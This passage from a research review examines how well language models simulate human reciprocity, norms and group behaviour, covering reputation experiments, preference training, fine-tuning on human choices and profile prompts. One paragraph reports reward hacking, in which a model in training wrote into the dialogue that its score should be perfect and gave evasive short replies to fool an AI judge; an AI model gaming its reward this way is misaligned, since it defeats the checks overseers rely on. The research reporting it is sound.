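The cooperation rates come from a mathematical model in which people follow fixed strategies and accept the language model's verdicts. The study therefore shows how language models judge, and what might follow if people adopted those judgments, but not whether a language model would itself help a person with a good record more often. Some evidence suggests that they do, since Leng and Yuan found choices consistent with both direct and indirect reciprocity in most of the eight older language models they tested.

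### Punishment, reward and reputation

A harder test is whether reputation changes what a whole group does. In REFLEX, Zheng and colleagues used miniature social experiments to compare simulated groups with classic human studies. The table shows the results of six of the experiments on this theme, each run 40 times. In every case, they expected the added feature to have a positive effect, based on a human study.

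| What the treatment adds | Runs with the expected direction | Runs with the opposite direction | Net directional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members can pay to punish each other | 36 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Traders in a labour market keep a stable identity | 36 | 4 | 0.800 |
| Online traders' records are public | 36 | 4 | 0.800 |
| Members can pay to reward each other | 29 | 10 | 0.475 |
| Members can gossip about each other | 27 | 12 | 0.375 |
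| Each person's record of helping is public | 16 | 22 | −0.150 |

Public records of helping made no consistent difference to how helpful the agents were. Their score was negative, but the 38 runs with an effect split 16 to 22, which would be quite ordinary if each run were a coin toss. It is also uncertain whether such records would increase helping among people. In the human study behind this task, published in 2000, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski showed players each other's history of giving and found that people gave more often to those who had given to others. They didn't compare this with hidden histories, so the expectation that public records increase helping is an inference from their result.

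One successful example is the punishment task, in which four agents play a public goods game and, in one condition, can pay to reduce each other's payoffs. In one run without punishment, average contributions fell from 46 per cent of what the agents had to nothing in five rounds. With punishment, they started at 49 per cent, rose to 56 and stayed there, although the agents punished low contributors only at the beginning. Averaged over all the models, contributions were 7 percentage points higher with punishment than without it in the first round, and about 35 points higher in the last.

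An agent can respond to punishment without any idea of what the others think of it. If its payoff drops when it contributes little, it can contribute more. A record of past help doesn't reduce anyone's payoff by itself, so it works only if other agents read it, prefer to help those who have helped, and expect everyone else to do the same. Zheng and colleagues placed both tasks at the same level of complexity, the second of four, so these extra steps may not explain the low score.

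Online trade doesn't fit a simple contrast between payoffs and reputation, because it is a task about reputation and the simulations still got the direction right in 36 of 40 runs. The difference may be in who benefits from using the record. A buyer who learns that a seller didn't deliver has a selfish reason to go elsewhere, and honest sellers then do better. In the helping task, an agent saves as much by refusing someone with a perfect record as by refusing a cheat. Only a norm of rewarding good behaviour, or concern for its own record, gives the agent a reason to treat them differently. The same explanation would cover the labour market, where an employer gains by recognising a worker who did a good job last time.

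Peer rewards fit this explanation less well. Rewards change payoffs as visibly as punishments do, but the score was only about half as high. This may be because a group has to keep paying for rewards, while a threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone complies, so simulated participants who stop rewarding each other can undo the effect. This is a guess. There was only one task of each kind, so the scenario or the wording of the prompt could be responsible instead.

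If the trouble is that agents don't see how a bad reputation will hurt them, then reasoning through the consequences should help. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among self-interested agents, quotes the reasoning of an agent in one of its games. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, a model that reasons before it answers. It worked out that refusing to help would gain it 1 point immediately but give it a bad reputation, reducing what it received from others from 5 points a round to 0, and it cooperated.

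A researcher could test how far this applies by adding a sentence to the REFLEX task that states what other agents have lost by refusing to help. If public records then increased helping, the models would have lacked knowledge of the consequences of a reputation rather than the ability to act on them.

Such a result would still not explain an important part of human reciprocity. An agent that helps only to protect its future income has no reason to help in the last round or when nobody will find out. A single-round trust game has no later rounds, yet human receivers return more than a third of the money on average.

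## Whether training on norms or on human choices closes the gap

If a simulated participant forgives every cheat or ignores a stranger's record of helping, the problem might be how the model was trained. Several teams have therefore trained models further to make them behave more like people. "Norm-aware training" could describe at least three approaches, which use different data and would probably improve different things.

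| What the model learns from | Example | What this could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what is appropriate | People rate leaving nothing beside a full tip jar 3 out of 9 | Judging what is appropriate |
| Raters' approval | Raters prefer the answer in which Mr. Garcia tips | Judging what is appropriate, and acting as raters would like |
| Records of human choices | The jar was full, and this customer left nothing | Predicting what people do, and choosing as they choose |

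None of these directly teaches a model to get group outcomes right, such as how full the jar is by evening. Those outcomes would become more accurate only if the simulated customers also responded correctly to what earlier customers had left.

### Training on ratings

A model trained on ratings should get better at giving them. American norms leave little room for improvement, since GPT-4.5 already came closer to the average rating than individual Americans did. Models have more room to improve on other societies, whose differences they underestimated.

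It is much less clear that such training would change a model's choices. GLM-5.3 did not act significantly more like people when its agents received its own predictions, so a lack of knowledge was probably not its main problem. But training might make a model apply a norm without a reminder, which models often failed to do in NormAct's simulated world.

To find out, researchers would have to train a model on ratings alone and compare its choices before and after. None of the three largest projects described below did this. The closest evidence comes from *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which sorted data on human behaviour into five areas: conversation, social skills, reasoning about other minds, role-play, and judgment and preference. The team trained a separate copy of a small model on each area, then measured how well each copy predicted human text in all five.

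Each copy did best in its own area. In other areas, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the copy trained there. Learning to predict people's judgments therefore carried over only partly to predicting how they talk and interact. But the judgment data mixed norm-like material with opinions and survey answers, and predicting text is quite different from making a choice such as whether to tip.

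### Training towards approval

Training a model on raters' approval can widen the gap between its choices and people's. A common method rewards the model for responses that raters like and penalises it for moving too far from the base model. The best possible balance between the two has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β makes the rewards matter more.

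Suppose a base model plays someone whose partner has just cheated her, and it retaliates 40 per cent of the time and forgives 60 per cent. Raters give forgiving a reward of 1 and retaliating a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. After training on these rewards, forgiving has a weight of 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and retaliating has a weight of 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.4. The new retaliation rate is 0.4 / (0.4 + 4.43), or about 8 per cent. If real people retaliate 40 per cent of the time, training has moved the model from the correct rate to one that is 32 percentage points too low.

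Training also changes the treatment effect. Suppose the base model defects 10 per cent of the time against a partner who has been kind, and the rewards are the same. After training, it defects 1.5 per cent of the time, so the effect of being cheated shrinks from 30 points to about 7. Had the two rates started at 90 and 60 per cent, they would have fallen to 55 and 17, and the effect would have grown to 38 points. A researcher who knows only the trained model's behaviour therefore can't recover the base model's effects by multiplying every effect by the same number.

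Real training only approximates the formula. Raters might also approve of retaliation against a cheat, and training would then make retaliation more common. Either way, the model moves towards what raters endorse. Shapira and colleagues use this to explain why base models were better at predicting people in repeated games.

A much broader comparison supports this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than the version its developers had trained further. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But for instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2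 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

The lack of variety that Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o's answers could explain part of this. But the trained models picked the most common human response less often than their base models did, which a lack of variety alone would not cause, so training must also have changed which response was most likely. Under the formula, for example, a base model that retaliates 60 per cent of the time would do so only 17 per cent of the time after training, so its usual response would switch from retaliating to forgiving. However, the differences were largest in experiments on language and reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about reciprocity.

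### Training on survey experiments

The most direct remedy is to train a model on people's choices. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an aligned model, on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the other 40.

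For each question in each condition, they compared the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's answers. Their error measure is the average distance answers would have to move along the response scale, from 0 to 1, for the two distributions to match.

| Source of the answers | Error in unseen experiments |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.203 |
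| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, asked to reason first | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 |
| A random resample of the real participants | 0.125 |

Training reduced the model's error by 26 per cent, about two-thirds of the possible improvement if the resample of real participants is the limit. But before training, the model did no better than uniform guessing, and asking it to reason first achieved over two-thirds of that reduction without training.

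The trained model became worse at predicting individuals, with its accuracy score falling from 72.9 to 69.5. Kolluri and colleagues explain this with an example of ten similar men, of whom five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. Always guessing 1 gives a smaller average error than guessing 0, 1 and 2 as often as the men choose them, but it misses the spread of their answers. The drop in individual accuracy is therefore acceptable when simulating an experiment.

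More seriously, the researchers did not score treatment effects. In a further test, they trained a smaller model on some conditions of an experiment and had it predict the others. The error fell by 71 per cent, to less than that of a resample of the real participants. They suggest that the model may be good at learning how conditions change people's answers. But it could have learned mainly how people answer each question in general, and Li and Ji found that realistic answers do not guarantee accurate treatment effects.

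SocSci210 also consists of people answering alone. It has no experiments in which one simulated participant's answer changes what the next one sees, so it can't show whether training would prevent a runaway hit in a music market.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on long sequences of choices, which are closer to what a participant does in a repeated game. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. They then added a small number of new parameters to Llama 3.1 70B and trained only these, using only the parts of each transcript where a person responded.

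Centaur gave a typical probability of about 64 per cent to the actual choices of people who were not in its training data, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the training and 57 per cent for psychological models built for each task. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported average log-likelihoods.) Centaur also predicted people better than Llama in experiments unlike those it had trained on, including logic problems and economic games. The 2026 comparison by Binz and colleagues again found an improvement on new tasks, averaging 0.28 standard deviations. Further training on human choices can evidently make a model more like people.

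A model that predicts people's choices well can still behave unlike them when it takes their place in an experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one option pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap halfway through. People notice the swap after a few rounds and switch options. Predicting that a person will repeat their last choice is therefore correct in nearly every round. But a simulated participant that follows this rule keeps choosing the same option long after the swap.

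Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it switched less clearly, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning model rather than from people, so this tests whether Centaur adapts, and only indirectly whether it is human-like.

Namazova and colleagues also used human data from a task in which people choose between two options either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices, because they can use what they learn. The number of choices is an experimental treatment, and Centaur did not reproduce its effect, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored and earned about as much as people in the same task. These findings can both be true, because Binz and colleagues measured average earnings and an overall tendency to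 explore, while Namazova and colleagues measured how choices changed with the number remaining.

The same weakness would matter a great deal for reciprocity. If a model predicts well because people tend to repeat their past choices, it may keep cooperating with a partner who has just started to cheat.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a commentary by several cognitive scientists, criticises Centaur on different grounds, arguing that it is moving towards a model of behaviour without cognition rather than a theory of the mind. That is a good reason not to treat Centaur as an explanation of why people reciprocate. A researcher who only wants to forecast an experiment doesn't need that explanation, as Namazova and colleagues accept, but still needs the model to behave realistically.

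Centaur may also help researchers decide what to study. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants in each of fifty experiments, and tested theories based on the simulated data against ten experiments with people. The paper reports that such theories can generalise to people. However, the experiments involved choices between pairs of options, and the simulated participants did not play against each other.

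### Rewarding human-like behaviour

Zhou and colleagues combined training on human data with rewards. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets. They then used rewards to train specialist models for 23 tasks and taught the first model to imitate the specialists' best responses.

The final model averaged 64.6 on the 23 tasks, a strong result for its size and close to GPT-5.5 at 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 65.5. On SocSci210 it scored 75.1, above an ordinary aligned model of the same size (73.6) but below the three leading models (77.2 to 78.0). The training data excluded individual test responses, but this doesn't guarantee that the test experiments were new to the model.

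In one clearly new setting, the model played a customer dealing with an AI agent in 165 retail and airline tasks. Its reactions to the agent scored 93.2 for similarity to people's, and real customers scored 93.5. So what it learned about conversation seems to carry over to new conversations. But each conversation had only one simulated person, and nobody changed a condition to see whether the model's reactions would change as people's would.

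The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward in two tasks that another language model judged. In one, it wrote into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. In the other, it gave short replies such as "I'm fine", which contained few details that the judge could mark as mistakes. Zhou and colleagues largely fixed both problems with penalties and different scoring. The reweighting formula applies here too, since training favours whatever earns a high reward, whether or not people behave that way.

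### Changing the description instead of the model

Training may be unnecessary if a better prompt works as well. The usual approach is to give the model a persona, but in a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, adding facts such as age, education and questionnaire results hardly changed how well models predicted individuals. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes simulated participants by how people behaved in earlier experiments.

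One language model reads the record of each person's game and writes a profile that scores features of their behaviour from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each score. Another model then plays new games with these profiles in its prompt. The researchers keep the features that bring the simulated results closest to the human ones, then test those features on different people playing under different rules.

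They tried this on three kinds of game. In the public goods games, players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips whose values are private. In the number game, two players each request an amount of money and get a bonus if their requests are related in a certain way, for example if one asks for exactly one unit less than the other. On the scale below, 0 is the score of an uninformed guess, and 100 means the simulated results are as close to the human results as a second human sample would typically be.

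| Game | No profile | Best general-purpose persona | One selected feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Number requests | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

In public goods games, simulated groups became most realistic when the model was told how sharply each player cuts her contributions after others free-ride or treat her badly. This trait is close to negative reciprocity. Some equally plausible features, including how readily a person makes promises, made the simulations worse.

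These results are among the most encouraging for interacting groups, but they have two important limits. First, the scores measure how closely simulated results match human results, not whether changing the rules has the right effect. In the number game, simulations without profiles did better when Na and colleagues checked each set of payoff rules separately. Second, in the public goods games, they took profiles only from earlier games with the same options for communication, reward and punishment. A simulated group that can punish is therefore based on people whose recorded behaviour already reflects punishment. This is sensible if such records exist, but it wouldn't tell a researcher what happens when a group can punish for the first time.

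Second, profiles don't transfer reliably between games. When the researchers used the best feature from the number game in the public goods games, the score fell to −68.0, far below the score without a profile. A profile from a trust game might also be useless or harmful in a music market.

### Waiting for larger models

A researcher could also wait for models to improve. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems and colleagues estimate what this would achieve, using 35 larger base models alongside the small ones they had used to measure the effect of computing power. They estimate that raising accuracy on one learning task from 72 to 90 per cent would take about 40 times as much computing power, which is a realistic increase. But on at least a third of the behavioural tasks, they don't expect scale alone to improve performance.

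Ziems and colleagues then tested whether training models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Centaur's dataset of human choices would help with five of the most stubborn tasks. On four of them, the largest models were not significantly better than the smallest. One of these four requires people to work out how the rewards of different options are related, and another measures attitudes to risk. On the fifth task, larger models did better. They suggest that its participants were unlike the people described in most of the models' original training text, and that training on human choices corrected this.

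The link between a model's general ability and how well it simulated survey answers was also much stronger for some countries than for others. General ability accounted for 60 per cent of the differences between models in simulating Canadians, but only 6 per cent in simulating Pakistanis. Researchers who study norms in places that English-language websites rarely discuss may therefore have to wait longest for accurate simulations.

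All these tests used base models and simulated one person at a time. Most researchers use aligned models, and the growing gap between aligned and base Qwen models suggests that alignment may cancel some of the benefit of scale. However, Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in more capable aligned models, so scale may improve how models respond to popularity even where it doesn't improve their attitudes to risk.

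### A test of all three kinds of training

Researchers could compare these approaches using four copies of one base model. They would train one copy on ratings of what is appropriate, one on raters' approval, and one on records of human choices, and leave the fourth unchanged. The three trained copies should get similar amounts of training, with no data from popularity or reciprocity experiments. All four would then take part in new popularity and reciprocity experiments with the same prompts.

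The popularity experiment could be a music market with new songs, in which some groups see download counts and others don't. For reciprocity, the researchers could randomly assign how much money the first player sends in a trust game and, in a separate helping game, whether players can see each other's records. REFLEX, by Zheng and colleagues, is a good template, but a new test should recruit people to do exactly the same tasks as the models, in groups of the same size, and compare the size of each effect as well as its direction.

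The results would help locate the problem. If the copy trained on ratings judged norms better but still returned the same share of money however much it received, more knowledge of norms would not be enough to produce reciprocity. If the copy trained on human choices responded to download counts as individuals do, but its markets still produced the wrong hits, the remaining error would lie in how choices build on each other. If the copy trained on approval returned more money than people do but hardly distinguished between generous and stingy senders, the training would have made it more generous but not improved its reciprocity.

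The researchers should run at least two independent sets of human groups. Music markets with identical songs can end up with different hits, so a simulated market that differs from one human market may be as realistic as another human market.
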